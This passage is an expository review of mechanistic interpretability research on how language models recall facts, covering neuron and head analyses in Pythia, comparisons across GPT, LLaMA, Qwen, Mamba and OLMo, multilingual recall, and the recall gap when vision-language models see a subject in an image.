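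MLP layer 1 only partly fits the idea that all early MLP layers serve the lookup. Replacing its output with an average lowered accuracy only from 94% to 90%, or from 85% to 81% when the lookup stopped at layer 6. But the layer seemed to affect whether the extracting heads attend to the name, perhaps by helping them detect that it belongs to an athlete. Google DeepMind's researchers found it relevant to the heads' keys but not to their values.

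A reduced model can reach high accuracy while losing much of the original's confidence, because accuracy depends only on which sport ranks first. Amplifying a correct signal raises confidence without changing that ranking. The team chose accuracy because it wanted to find where the knowledge comes from, not every component that amplifies the signal.

### Neurons that check for a full name

The researchers reduced the circuit to MLP layers 2 to 6 and limited its inputs to two-token names, which it classified by sport with 86% accuracy. They then tried to work out what individual neurons do. These layers contain about 50,000 neurons, each made up of one column of W_in and the matching row of W_out.

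The simplest way to recognise a name is a neuron that computes

ReLU(is_Michael + is_Jordan − 1)

A neuron can detect a two-token name by outputting 1 if both tokens are present and 0 otherwise. Using one neuron per athlete would be wasteful, so under the hypothesis the team tested, called single-step detokenization, each neuron responds to many names and each name activates many neurons. Each neuron adds facts about all the athletes it responds to. For a given name, the correct facts add up across neurons, while the wrong ones mostly do not.

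On this hypothesis, each important neuron reads the name's tokens directly and writes the facts directly, so the five MLP layers should not need one another's outputs. But when the team cut the connections between pairs of layers, by replacing what one layer passed to another with an average, performance dropped noticeably, especially for connections from layer 2. (This is not conclusive. Layer 2 might only transform all names in some fixed way that the later layers expect.)

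The hypothesis also implies that the same neurons matter for every fact about a person, because the model has to recognise the same name each time. The Google DeepMind team found nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model could complete, including his sport, his college, his shirt number and the film *Space Jam*. They replaced each neuron's output with its average, one neuron at a time, and measured the effect on each fact. The effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated, except for a moderate correlation between the year he joined the NBA and the year he played at the Olympics.

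A further test measured where the check for the full name takes place. For any neuron, let A mean that the first name is "Michael" and B that the surname is "Jordan", and let E be the neuron's average activation over names of each type:

nonlinear excess = E(A and B) − E(B only) − E(A only) + E(neither)

A neuron that responds only to the full name gets 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, while one that adds separate responses to the two tokens gets 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. The team computed this quantity before and after each neuron's nonlinear function, to separate neurons that perform the check from neurons that receive its result. They then weighted each neuron's increase across the function by its direct effect on L16H20. For the median athlete, these increases accounted for only about 23% of the total excess reaching the head. Most of the neurons' direct contribution must therefore build on checks made by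 earlier neurons.

The researchers warn that this measurement required many subjective choices, although they found the result robust to these choices. Together with the Michael Jordan test, the result makes the single-step hypothesis very unlikely, at least in its simple form.

### Scrambling the name before looking it up

Their other main hypothesis, hash and lookup, has an intermediate step in which the first MLP layers scramble the summed tokens, so that "Michael Jordan" gets a vector almost unrelated to those of "Michael Smith" and "Tim Jordan". Later layers then map the scrambled vectors to sports. After the scrambling, a single neuron could respond to both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan without also responding to Michael Duncan.

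The Google DeepMind team tested for scrambling by swapping the surnames within pairs of known names. If an MLP layer were linear, its average output for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would equal its average output for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. The team divided the distance between these averages by the distance for unrelated names, so that 0 means the linear structure is intact and 1 means it is completely broken. Most layers scored between 0.6 and 0.7. With randomly shuffled weights, the layers scored 0.2 to 0.4, which suggests that training made them break up the structure more than an arbitrary MLP would.

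However, the accuracy of probes trained to predict the sport rose fairly smoothly from the earliest layers, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. If the early layers only scrambled the name, the sport should not be readable until the lookup begins. Known names also produced larger MLP outputs than unknown names, even in layers 1 and 2, whereas a scrambling step that ignores what the model has learned should produce outputs of similar size for both. The strong form of the hypothesis is therefore false. A weaker form, in which the early layers scramble the name and look up some of the answer at the same time, fits the results but is hard to test because it rules out so few outcomes.

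Neuron 6045 in layer 5 did have a recognisable role. It responds more to baseball players than to other athletes and raises the baseball logit through L16H20. Replacing its output with the average increased the loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, equivalent to a fall in the typical probability of the right answer from about 85% to 75%. The neuron partly amplifies an existing baseball signal, but it still separated baseball players from other athletes almost as well after the team removed the most obvious such signals from its input weights. Its role outside this task is less clear, since it also responds to the word "External" in the heading "External Links".

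Nanda and colleagues concluded that the lookup is distributed across several MLP layers and "not localisable to specific neurons or even a single layer". They stopped after six to seven months of full-time work and recommended treating the early layers as a black box that turns a name into a vector from which attributes can be read.

### Why extraction was easier to explain

A few heads do most of the extraction, and each head is a linear map once its attention weights are fixed. Researchers can interpret and check both the map's input, which contains a direction for a sport, and its output, which raises the logit of a word. Hundreds of athletes share the same direction, so one description of head L16H20 covers all of them.

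The lookup offers no such economy. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball does not help anyone work out what George Brett plays. In its analysis of memorisation, Google DeepMind's team argues that if a task has no general rule, there is no reason to expect meaningful intermediate steps in a network that performs it. One can always describe a neuron by listing its responses, for example

3 × is_LeBron_James + 1 × is_Aaron_Judge + ...

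and describe the network as a sum of such lists. That description is exact, but it only restates the table of facts that the network has memorised. The researchers also trained small networks to map pairs of integers to random labels, where they controlled all the data, and found these no easier to interpret.

The argument explains why there may be no neat account of the lookup, but it doesn't prove that there is none. Recalling athletes' sports is not purely memorisation, since separate tokens give 50% accuracy, and a network could organise even memorised facts in a regular way. *Fact Finding* tested only two families of hypotheses in detail. It also used only 1,500 facts to study 50,000 neurons that presumably help store many thousands of other facts, so the role of any one neuron was poorly determined.

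### Three sports, one prompt and selected athletes

A probe only needs to separate three sports, and guessing is right a third of the time. High accuracy on this task doesn't show that one head could distinguish hundreds of cities or employers. All the prompts also use the same relation, so the study can't show how a different question would change what the heads do.

The selected athletes may include some whose sport the model guessed by luck. If the model had stored nothing about 1,000 athletes and picked one of the three sports at random for each, about 333 answers would be correct. Requiring a probability above 50% reduces this problem, because the model should rarely assign that much probability to a guess. The requirement also restricts the study to confident correct answers, which may use a cleaner circuit than uncertain or mistaken ones.

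In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) later trained probes on the sports of 1,567 athletes in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. In each model, the sport became much easier to read over a limited range of layers. This supports a lookup stage in larger models, but the study did not test whether they have a head like L16H20 that also writes the sport back at the name.

Models may combine tokens differently in other settings. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) examines words split into several tokens in twelve models. In these models, a few heads in layer 1 send a weak signal from the preceding token to the last one, and the layer 1 MLP combines that signal with the last token. In the Pythia study, however, the layer 1 MLP contributed little to finding the sport. Joining pieces of a word may be a different task from joining a first name to a surname. *Word Factory*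 also reports that the depth of the process depends on how a model encodes position.

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest challenge to a fully distributed lookup. For each of 200 well-known people, places and other entities, the researchers searched for the single MLP neuron that responded most strongly and consistently to prompts about it. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of these neurons were in layers 0 to 5. In 131 of the 200 cases, recall about the entity was selectively damaged when they reversed the sign of its neuron's output and amplified it. Doing this to the Obama neuron lowered the score for recalling facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996.

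They also tested whether activating an entity's neuron could stand in for its name. They replaced the name in a question with "X", set the vector at that position to the average over many entities, and activated one entity's neuron there. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, its top five predicted words included a correct answer 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated a different entity's neuron.

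These results are evidence against the idea that no single neuron matters much for recalling facts about a person, but they conflict less with the Pythia results than they first seem to. Reversing and amplifying a neuron's output is a stronger intervention than replacing it with an average, and some of the Qwen neurons are in layers 0 and 1, which the Michael Jordan test did not cover. Yona and colleagues also found weaker and less consistent effects in the six other models they tested. Most importantly, finding a neuron that identifies Obama does not explain how later layers get from his identity to his spouse or birthplace. Nanda and colleagues had thought the model might represent each person's identity at an intermediate stage, but doubted that finding this representation would fully explain how the MLP weights perform the lookup.

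*Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) constructs MLP layers that store a chosen set of facts, instead of trying to decode the layers of a trained model. In a later review of *Fact Finding*, Nanda called its results fairly negative and noted that little work had built on it, but he still counted its circuit analysis among the studies of factual recall he trusted most.

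## Does the account hold for other models and at other points in training?

The most detailed evidence for the three-stage account comes from GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia, which have similar designs and were trained mainly on English text. Researchers studied them only after training. Models with a different design or more multilingual training data could recall facts differently, and so could the same model early in training.

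### Building the subject's vector in four model families

In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues compared 17 models with 0.1 to 14 billion parameters from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families. For each model they took 100 CounterFact prompts that it completed correctly. They then intervened on the attention and MLP outputs at the subject's last token in three ways:

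| Intervention | What the researchers did | Sign that a component matters |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring | Added noise to the subject, then put back a component's output from the intact run | The answer's probability recovers |
| Severing | Restored the subject's vector after adding noise, but kept the noisy output of one type of component | Much of the recovery disappears |
| Knocking out | Set the attention or MLP outputs of five consecutive layers to zero | The vector yields fewer words related to the subject |

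The third intervention adapts the test that Geva and colleagues used for enrichment. It also counts near-synonyms, so "laptop" matches "computer".

In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, restoring early MLP outputs brought back much of the answer's probability, and knocking them out removed many related words. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, restoring or knocking out early attention outputs had large effects. Severing gave a different result. When the researchers severed the layers where the effects were most concentrated, the recovery shrank by these amounts:

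| Model | Attention severed | MLP severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this measure, Qwen depends on its MLP layers about as much as LLaMA does. Choe and colleagues suggest that information takes other paths when an attention layer is severed, and they give more weight to the knockout. But the knockout counts related words, not whether the model can still give the answer, so it cannot settle the disagreement.

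Both results could be right. A restored attention output may bring clean information about the name to the subject's last token, where MLP layers then process it. In the severing test, the restored vector may already contain that information, so later attention outputs would add little. Early attention would then supply important information in Qwen without replacing the MLP layers.

The pattern in Qwen remained when the researchers used only single-token subjects, so the need to join the tokens of a name does not explain the difference between the families. The researchers also could not explain it by MLP width, number of heads, type of attention or vocabulary size. For example, Qwen2.5-1.5B has 336 heads and Qwen2.5-14B has 1,920, and both rely on early attention, but GPT-2 XL, with 1,200, relies on early MLP layers.

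The DeepSeek model in the table is a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its larger R1 model, so it is not independent evidence. A LLaMA model that DeepSeek trained in the same way relied on early MLP layers, as other LLaMA models do. The difference therefore seems to come from the base model, not DeepSeek's additional training.

Some models also differ from the rest of their family. Early attention also contributed in GPT-2 Large. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, restoring attention outputs had no clear effect, but knocking out the early ones removed many related words. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model based on Qwen gave inconsistent results.

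All three interventions act at the subject's position, so they test how the model builds the subject's vector, not how it extracts the attribute from that vector at the last token. A model could use early attention to build the vector and still extract the attribute as Geva and colleagues describe. In Agarwal's patching experiments on Qwen2.5-3B, for example, the relation took effect at the last token before the subject did, as usual.

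### Recall in several languages

Fierro and colleagues also used causal tracing, in English and several other languages, to study how models build the subject's vector. In EuroLLM and mT5-xl, restoring early MLP outputs at the subject's last token helped the model recover the answer, as in GPT-2 XL. In XGLM, restoring early MLP or attention outputs at that token had no clear effect, even in English. The early MLP stage is therefore not universal among transformers, although subject information still reaches XGLM's last token late, as in English models.

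The order in which the relation and the output language reach the last token also varies. In XGLM and EuroLLM, the relation comes first: after a transplant from an English prompt, these models often gave the attribute that the English prompt asked for, but in the language of the receiving prompt. The share of such answers depended on the model and the language:

| Language of the receiving prompt | XGLM | EuroLLM | mT5-xl |
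|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 65% | 62% | 6% |
| Korean | 41% | 71% | 2% |
| Spanish | 18% | 42% | 1% |
| Vietnamese | 9% | 4% | 1% |

Some cells are based on few examples, such as 46 for Korean in XGLM. Still, the contrast is large with mT5-xl, where the relation and the language reach the last token at about the same layers. Fierro and colleagues suggest this is because mT5-xl's decoder can read the encoder's finished vectors at every layer. In XGLM and EuroLLM, the vectors at earlier positions change from layer to layer, so the last token may have to read each kind of information when it becomes available.

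These experiments used only facts that the model recalled correctly, so the results may not describe what happens when recall in a language fails. XGLM correctly completed 44% of the English prompts but only 20% of the Russian ones.

Lu and colleagues used patching to find the five most important heads in Llama-3.2-3B for each of ten relations in English. They then removed those heads while the model answered in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French or Spanish. Accuracy dropped substantially on prompts the model had answered correctly, so the model uses some of the same heads across languages. Removing the heads changed little on prompts it had answered wrongly, which suggests the model had barely used them for those prompts.

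The model answered 21% of the non-English prompts correctly. In 78% of the errors, the correct English answer was not the top word at layer 21 either, which suggests that the failure came before translation. The relation also appeared less often at the last token, where the English relation word or an equivalent was the top word at layer 16 in 33% of non-English prompts, compared with 43% of English ones.

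To strengthen this step, Lu and colleagues averaged the last token's vector at layer 3 over prompts with five worked examples. They doubled this average and added it to the last token's vector in prompts without examples. The relation word then came first more often, and so did the correct English answer. The average probably strengthens a general signal to recall a fact, since it mixes ten relations and can hardly identify the one in a given prompt. Together with a second vector that promoted translation, it raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on average.

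For 123 of the 508 correct non-English answers, the English answer was not the top word at layer 21. The model may have recalled these facts more directly, without passing through English, or the English answer may have been present but ranked lower.

### Recall without standard attention

Mamba has neither attention heads nor separate MLP layers. Each of its layers passes information forward through a state that it updates at every token:

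s_t = A_t s_(t−1) + B_t u_t

y_t = C_t s_t

Here s_t is the state after token t, u_t is the input at that token and y_t is the output. A_t determines how much of the old state remains, B_t what enters it, and C_t what the current position reads from it. The contribution of an earlier token j to a later token i is therefore

C_i · A_i ⋯ A_(j+1) · B_j · u_j

The factor in front of u_j is similar to an attention weight, and Endy and colleagues set it to zero to block a connection. But a short convolution mixes neighbouring tokens before this step. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) considered it difficult to cut a single connection cleanly, partly because of this mixing. They replaced a token's input to both the convolution and the step after it with an average, which hides that token from all later tokens in the chosen layers.

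In patching experiments on Mamba-2.8B, which has 64 layers, restoring the vector at the subject's last token strongly affected the answer up to about layer 46. After that, the effect moved to the last token of the prompt. Hiding the subject in layers 43 to 48 also did considerable damage, which fits with a late transfer of subject information.

The components' roles were less clearly divided than in GPT models. The outputs of the state update mattered mostly at the last token in late layers, much like attention outputs in GPT models. But no component matched GPT's MLP layers in having a strong effect only at the subject.

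Sen Sharma and colleagues also approximated the step from the subject's vector to the answer with a linear map, estimated from five examples per relation. The map reproduced more than half of the answers for 10 of 26 factual relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia-2.8B. It worked poorly in both models for relations with many possible answers. The two designs are therefore also similar in which facts a linear map can extract.

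The evidence on the relation is less consistent. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that hiding the non-subject tokens in the early-middle layers lowered the answer's probability by up to 50%, whereas Endy and colleagues found that the last token depended on the relation only in later layers. The different interventions could explain this. Hiding a relation word also keeps its information from reaching other words, while Endy and colleagues cut only its connection to the last token. Information about the relation could first spread among the prompt's words and reach the last token later.

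Endy and colleagues also sorted the channels in each layer by how quickly they lose old information. A channel that keeps 99% of its state at each step still has about 90% after ten tokens, while one that keeps half has about 0.1% left. Blocking the slowest third of channels between the subject and the last token did about as much damage as blocking all of them. Blocking the fastest third did little damage, as one would expect, because those channels keep almost nothing after several tokens.

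When Endy and colleagues blocked the last token from reading itself in the last nine layers of Mamba-1, the correct answer's probability rose to nearly 1, however low it had been before. This result remains unexplained, but it means that in this architecture, the change in probability after a knockout does not always measure how much useful information the blocked connection carried.

### How components change during training

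Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, tracked the 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLP layers of OLMo-7B, an open model with public training snapshots. They analysed 40 snapshots from the first 838 billion tokens of training and the finished model, which was trained on 2.7 trillion tokens. Their 160 facts covered ten relations, and the finished model gave each correct answer a probability above 75%.

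For each token, they traced the model's prediction back through the network and kept the components whose contribution exceeded a threshold. They then calculated how often each component was among those kept, averaged over a particular group of tokens. A head received a role if this average was above 10%, and the broadest role took precedence:

| Role | Tokens for which the head contributes | Heads at the start | Heads at the end |
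|---|---|---|---|
| General | The sentence as a whole | 94 | 233 |
| Entity | The subject and the attribute | 0 | 13 |
| Relation-answer | The attribute, for facts of one relation | 8 | 78 |
| Fact-answer | The attribute, for one fact | 11 | 99 |
| Inactive | None of these | 911 | 601 |

(The figures for entity and inactive heads follow from the totals.) The share of active heads grew from 11% to 41%, and the specialised roles grew fastest. These roles describe when a head contributes, not which words it reads, so they do not correspond to subject heads and relation heads. A relation-answer head, for example, could read mainly from either the subject or the relation.

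From one snapshot to the next, 95% of general heads kept their role, compared with 72% of relation-answer heads and 48% of fact-answer heads. Another 29% of fact-answer heads became inactive, and 21% became relation-answer heads. Between 419 and 838 billion tokens, heads switched from inactive to fact-answer 427 times and from fact-answer to inactive 402 times.

Some of this turnover probably comes from the definition, because a head can gain or lose the fact-answer role when its contribution to a single answer crosses the threshold, even if its weights barely change. Hakimi and colleagues also compared the last snapshot, from less than a third of the way through training, with the finished model. The overlap between their fact-answer heads was only 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the snapshot is so early, the low overlap does not show that these heads were still changing rapidly at the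 end of training.

Most MLP layers kept a general role. Many moved to a relation-answer role at around 150 billion tokens, when accuracy passed 80%, but specialised layers usually returned to the general role later. Hakimi and colleagues caution that their method favours this result, because they used a threshold of 90% for MLP layers and a whole layer contains many neurons that may specialise in different things.

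The model learned some relations much earlier than others. It reached 80% accuracy after about 104 billion tokens on a group consisting mainly of relations about places, but took about 293 billion to do so on authors, chief executives and film directors. Hakimi and colleagues link the delay to the greater complexity of relations whose answers are names. Frequency is another plausible cause, because the entities in the first group appeared on average 46 times as often in the text the researchers counted.

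None of this shows when extraction heads appear during training. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) offers more direct evidence from models that learn attributes of individuals. Their recall plateaus before it improves, and the paper attributes this plateau to the formation of attention circuits for recall. To test this, the researchers restarted training from scratch with attention patterns imposed from different stages of an earlier run. If useful patterns form during the plateau, learning should be faster with patterns from near its end than with patterns from before it.

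The results supported the idea that an attention circuit forms during the plateau, but the paper had to combine them with a further result to conclude that this is the extraction circuit. The timing also fits the simplified transformer of Nichani and colleagues, which learns to use the relation before the subject.

### Evidence by model family and size

Late reading of the subject has the broadest support, including in models without standard attention. Evidence for the other steps varies more:

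| Models | Supported by experiments | Differences and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, 1.5–6B | Enrichment by early MLP layers, late reading of the subject, extraction by attention | The early relation effect partly reflects general context |
| Pythia, 2.8–6.9B | Extraction by individual heads | Relation heads are less independent of the subject in the larger model |
| Llama 3, 1–8B | Late reading of the subject; shared heads across languages (3B) | MLP layers contribute strongly to the answer in the 8B model |
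| Qwen2.5, 0.5–14B | Relation takes effect before the subject (3B) | Early attention helps build the subject's vector, but methods disagree on how much |
| XGLM and EuroLLM, 7.5–9B | Late reading of the subject; relation arrives before output language | MLP layers often produce the attribute outside English |
| mT5-xl, 3.7B | Late reading of the subject; extraction by attention to the encoder | Relation and output language arrive together |
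| Mamba, 0.1–7B | Late reading of the subject | No attention heads; results on the relation conflict |
| OLMo, 7B | More heads contribute to recall as training proceeds | What those heads read and write |

For models above 14 billion parameters, the evidence covers individual steps of the mechanism separately. Elhelo and Geva found heads in Llama-3.1-70B whose weights link countries to their capitals, and Variengien and Winsor moved a request between prompts in Llama 2 70B. These results show that parts of the mechanism exist in models this large, but not that the parts work together as they do in the smaller models.

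## What happens when the subject is shown in an image?

A user can show a vision-language model, which accepts both images and text, a photograph of the Colosseum and ask which country the building is in. The prompt doesn't name the Colosseum, so the early layers can't build up its attributes at the last token of its name. Comparing these models' answers about named and pictured subjects helps show how much extraction depends on what earlier layers have written.

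### How an image enters a language model

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, distinguish three kinds of vision-language model. An adapter model joins a pretrained vision encoder to a pretrained language model. The encoder cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a vector, and a small network, the adapter, maps these vectors into the space of the language model's token vectors:

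image tokens = W · g(image)

Here g is the encoder and W is the adapter. The language model then processes the image tokens together with the question's tokens. PaliGemma-3B, the main model studied in *Process then Retrieve* (Shanbhag, Mandala and colleagues, 2026), turns a 448 by 448 pixel image into 1,024 image tokens.

A native model learns from images and text together from the start of its training, but it can have the same layout as an adapter model. Venhoff and colleagues class Gemma 3 as native, but *Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad and colleagues, 2025) notes that it also passes an encoder's output to a language model as tokens. In a cross-attention model, the image takes up no positions in the text, and extra attention blocks inside the language model read the encoder's vectors directly.

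When the subject is shown in an image, the model has to recognise the entity and then recall the fact. This resembles a two-hop question such as "Who is the mother of the inventor of transistors?", where the model must first work out who the inventor was. To measure recall separately, researchers have to leave out the entities that the model fails to recognise.

### How much recall suffers

Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, collected about 15,400 images of celebrities, landmarks, paintings and brand logos, with at least two questions for each. They asked each model to name the subject of an image. If it succeeded, they asked it the questions once with the name and once with the image:

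| Model | Accuracy with the name | Accuracy with the image |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 45.3% | 27.6% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B, CLIP encoder | 37.8% | 21.6% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B, SigLIP encoder | 37.7% | 20.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 65.6% | 53.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 47.6% | 43.3% |

When the question was about a pictured person's spouse, parent or child, a common mistake was to name the pictured person. One would expect this error if the subject reached the last token without the requested attribute. In some cases the image helped, as when a French national team shirt suggests which language a player speaks. The measured gap may therefore understate the difficulty of recall.

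In *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4V, with stricter controls. They kept a question only if the model recognised the entity, answered correctly when given both the image and the name, and could not guess the answer from an uninformative image. Accuracy averaged 85% when the question named the entity and 42% when an image showed it instead. The gap was widest for handwritten digits. The models answered sums such as "5 + 17" correctly 99% of the time in text, but only 31% of the time when an image supplied the 5. Addition requires no stored fact about an entity, so part of the problem seems to be that the models have trouble using what an image shows in any further step.

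Venhoff and colleagues compared the widest range of models. They had GPT-4.1 write questions about Wikipedia images and ran each of 14 models until it had answered 1,000 questions about entities it recognised. For adapter and cross-attention models, the comparison was with the text-only model from which developers had built them. Some of the results were:

| Model | Kind | Accuracy from text | Accuracy from image | Relative drop |
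|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | Adapter | 41% | 23% | 44% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Adapter | 30% | 19% | 37% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Adapter | 44% | 28% | 36% |
| Pixtral-12B | Adapter | 41% | 36% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Adapter | 30% | 28% | 7% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Native | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | Cross-attention | 36% | 31% | 14% |

The last column gives the drop as a share of the text accuracy, as Venhoff and colleagues do. LLaVA-MORE-8B's accuracy, for example, fell 18 points from 41%, a drop of 44%. Eleven of the 14 models recalled less from images than from text. The two Gemma 3 models did equally well with both, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B improved from 49% to 53%. With 1,000 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so drops of two or three points, such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B's, could be due to chance.

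Training on images can also make a language model forget facts, which could explain some of the gap between a LLaVA model and its original text model. It can't explain all of the gap, because Cohen's and Ashok's teams found large gaps within the same vision-language model when they compared its answers about subjects named in text with its answers about subjects shown in images.

### When the image's identity reaches the question

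Cohen and colleagues patched the image tokens of three LLaVA models to find out when information about the pictured entity's identity reaches later positions. They asked a model to name the subject of one image, such as LeBron James. At one layer, they replaced the vectors at all the image positions with those from a run on another image, such as the Spotify logo. If the model still answers "LeBron James", later positions already had enough information from the original image to determine the answer. If it answers "Spotify", either they did not, or the new information overrode what they had.

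LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has 32 layers, switched from naming the injected entity to naming the original one at about layer 20. LLaVA-MORE-8B switched at layer 17 with the SigLIP encoder and at layer 24 with CLIP. That leaves between 8 and 15 layers to recall a fact. Attention knockout gave a similar result for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Blocking later positions from attending to the image in the last third of the layers had little effect on naming, but blocking them throughout the second half made naming collapse.

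These experiments show when the identity moves, but not when the image vectors first contain it. To test that, Cohen and colleagues froze the image vectors at an early layer and kept them unchanged up to layer 20, while the other positions went on reading them. With the vectors frozen at the input, LLaVA-MORE-8B still named nearly 50% of the entities with the SigLIP encoder and over 30% with CLIP, so the encoder had already supplied enough information to identify many of them. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the image vectors had to pass through about 13 layers before it caught up with the other two.

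If recall fails because recognition takes too many layers, entities that a model can identify early should show a smaller gap. Cohen and colleagues found the opposite in percentage points:

| Model and entities | With the name | With the image | Drop in points | Image as a share of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, identified early | 44.2% | 26.0% | 18.2 | 59% |
| CLIP, identified late | 34.7% | 19.2% | 15.4 | 55% |
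| SigLIP, identified early | 41.7% | 23.4% | 18.3 | 56% |
| SigLIP, identified late | 33.8% | 16.8% | 17.0 | 50% |

The last column, calculated from their figures, weakens this objection. The models know more about the entities they identify early, so they can lose more, but they keep a larger share of that knowledge when given an image. The advantage is small, though, and Cohen and colleagues suggest that the identity may be present early in the image vectors without reaching the question's tokens in time to help.

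### Evidence that the early MLP layers are left out

Venhoff and colleagues tested which parts of the models take part in recall. They added noise to the entity's tokens, either its name or its image, and estimated how much each layer's attention and MLP outputs mattered. Their method, attribution patching, approximates the effect of patching from gradients:

attribution = | Σ_d G_d · (H_d intact − H_d noisy) |

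H_d is entry d of an output vector at one position. G_d is the rate at which the difference between the intact and noisy predictions changes with that entry. An output scores highly if the noise changed it and the prediction is sensitive to the change.

In the text models, the early layers at the entity's name and the middle-to-late layers at the last token stood out. Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B had both sites when they were given an image, but the three LLaVA models had only the last-token site. For each model, the scores come from 100 questions it had answered correctly, so LLaVA models can recall some facts without the early site.

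The researchers then trained linear probes to identify which of 50 kinds of object an image showed. In the LLaVA models, the probes did poorly in the early layers and improved sharply from the middle layers onward. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they did well at every layer. The probes were applied to vectors averaged over the question's tokens, not the image's, so they show when the object's identity reaches the question's tokens. The result is therefore compatible with the freezing experiment, in which image vectors often identified the entity from the start.

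### Restoring what the early layers would have written

To test causation, Venhoff and colleagues selected questions that a text model had answered correctly but the LLaVA model built from it had not. They recorded the outputs of the text model's early MLP layers at the entity's name, then substituted them into the LLaVA model's early layers. The LLaVA prompt contained no name to mark where the outputs should go, so they estimated the effect of each possible starting position and used the best one.

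On average, this recovered the right answer for 35% of the questions, compared with 16% when the researchers chose the position at random. This is good evidence that the LLaVA models can still use such outputs when they receive them. But the comparison favours the chosen position, because the researchers selected it partly by how much the patch would raise the text model's answer, which was correct for all these questions. They also reported the best of several layer ranges. The patch may therefore recover less when nobody knows the answer in advance.

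Back-patching, which recovered 13%, uses only the model's own vectors. The researcher runs the model once, copies vectors from later layers into earlier ones, and runs it again, so that the recognised entity passes through the earlier layers a second time. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) introduced the method and reports that it often corrects failed answers to two-hop questions in text. The paper attributes these failures to the model resolving the first hop only after the layers that hold the information for the second.

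That sequence does not hold for every chain of facts. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that in four-step questions, Llama 3 8B's final answer could become readable before the intermediate entities. But they saw no such reversal in two-step questions, and a question about a pictured subject has two steps.

The 13% may understate what back-patching can do. In LLaVA-1.5-13B, Venhoff and colleagues copied vectors from layers 27 to 37 into layers 13 to 23, so the image did not pass through the earliest MLP layers again. Nikankin and colleagues searched more widely for the best layers in Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B. Back-patching the image tokens closed an average of about 32% of the gap between images and text across five tasks, including counting and arithmetic. But it raised accuracy on factual recall by only 0.3 to 2.4 percentage points. Nikankin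 and colleagues suggest that identifying an entity may also require better processing at the question's tokens, which back-patching the image does not provide.

### Late recognition or an unfamiliar form?

Lateness may not be the only reason early MLP layers contribute little. Venhoff and colleagues found that LLaVA's image tokens are almost at right angles to raw word vectors, with average cosine similarities of 0.06 to 0.08. *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) instead compared image tokens with the vectors of words in sentences, at several layers. On this comparison, an average of 68% of image tokens across 15 models had a recognisable meaning. For example, one patch of a church tower matched "clocks" in a sentence about a large tower with clocks.

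Image tokens at the input most resembled text vectors from the middle layers, often around layer 8 or 16. So they could already carry meaning but be hard for the early MLP layers to use, because those layers normally process much rawer text vectors. If so, recognizing the subject earlier would not be enough, because the image vectors would also need to be in a form those layers can use.

Krojer and colleagues did not test how these meanings affect a model's answers, and "clocks" does not identify a particular tower. The measure also doesn't separate good models from poor ones. In both LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B, 55% to 62% of image tokens had recognisable meanings, but Cohen and colleagues found a much larger recall gap in LLaVA than in Qwen.

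Shanbhag and colleagues report that PaliGemma-3B's image vectors change little through most of its 18 layers, and that the last token attends to them most in layers near the end. Copying image vectors from layers 2 to 4 into layers 15 to 17 hardly changed the prediction, while doing the same with text vectors changed it drastically. But the text positions include the last token, from which the model makes its prediction, so this contrast is less informative than it looks. The experiments also used counting questions and captions, so they do not test factual recall.

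### What the heads can still extract

Suppose a head in layer 20 reads an image token that identifies the Colosseum but carries little information about Italy. Later processing at that token can't change what the head has already read. The head can copy the identity to the last token, or write "Italy" there if its own weights link the two. A later head or MLP layer may still produce the answer, but only if it can link the Colosseum to Italy as the early layers would have done.

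A LLaVA model in this position resembles GPT-2 XL in an experiment by Geva and colleagues. They gave the model's upper heads barely processed subject vectors, which reduced extraction but didn't stop it. The logit lens also shows a delay in LLaVA. Ashok and colleagues found that successful answers gained most of their probability at the last token around layers 15 to 25, while answers that gained most of it later were often wrong.

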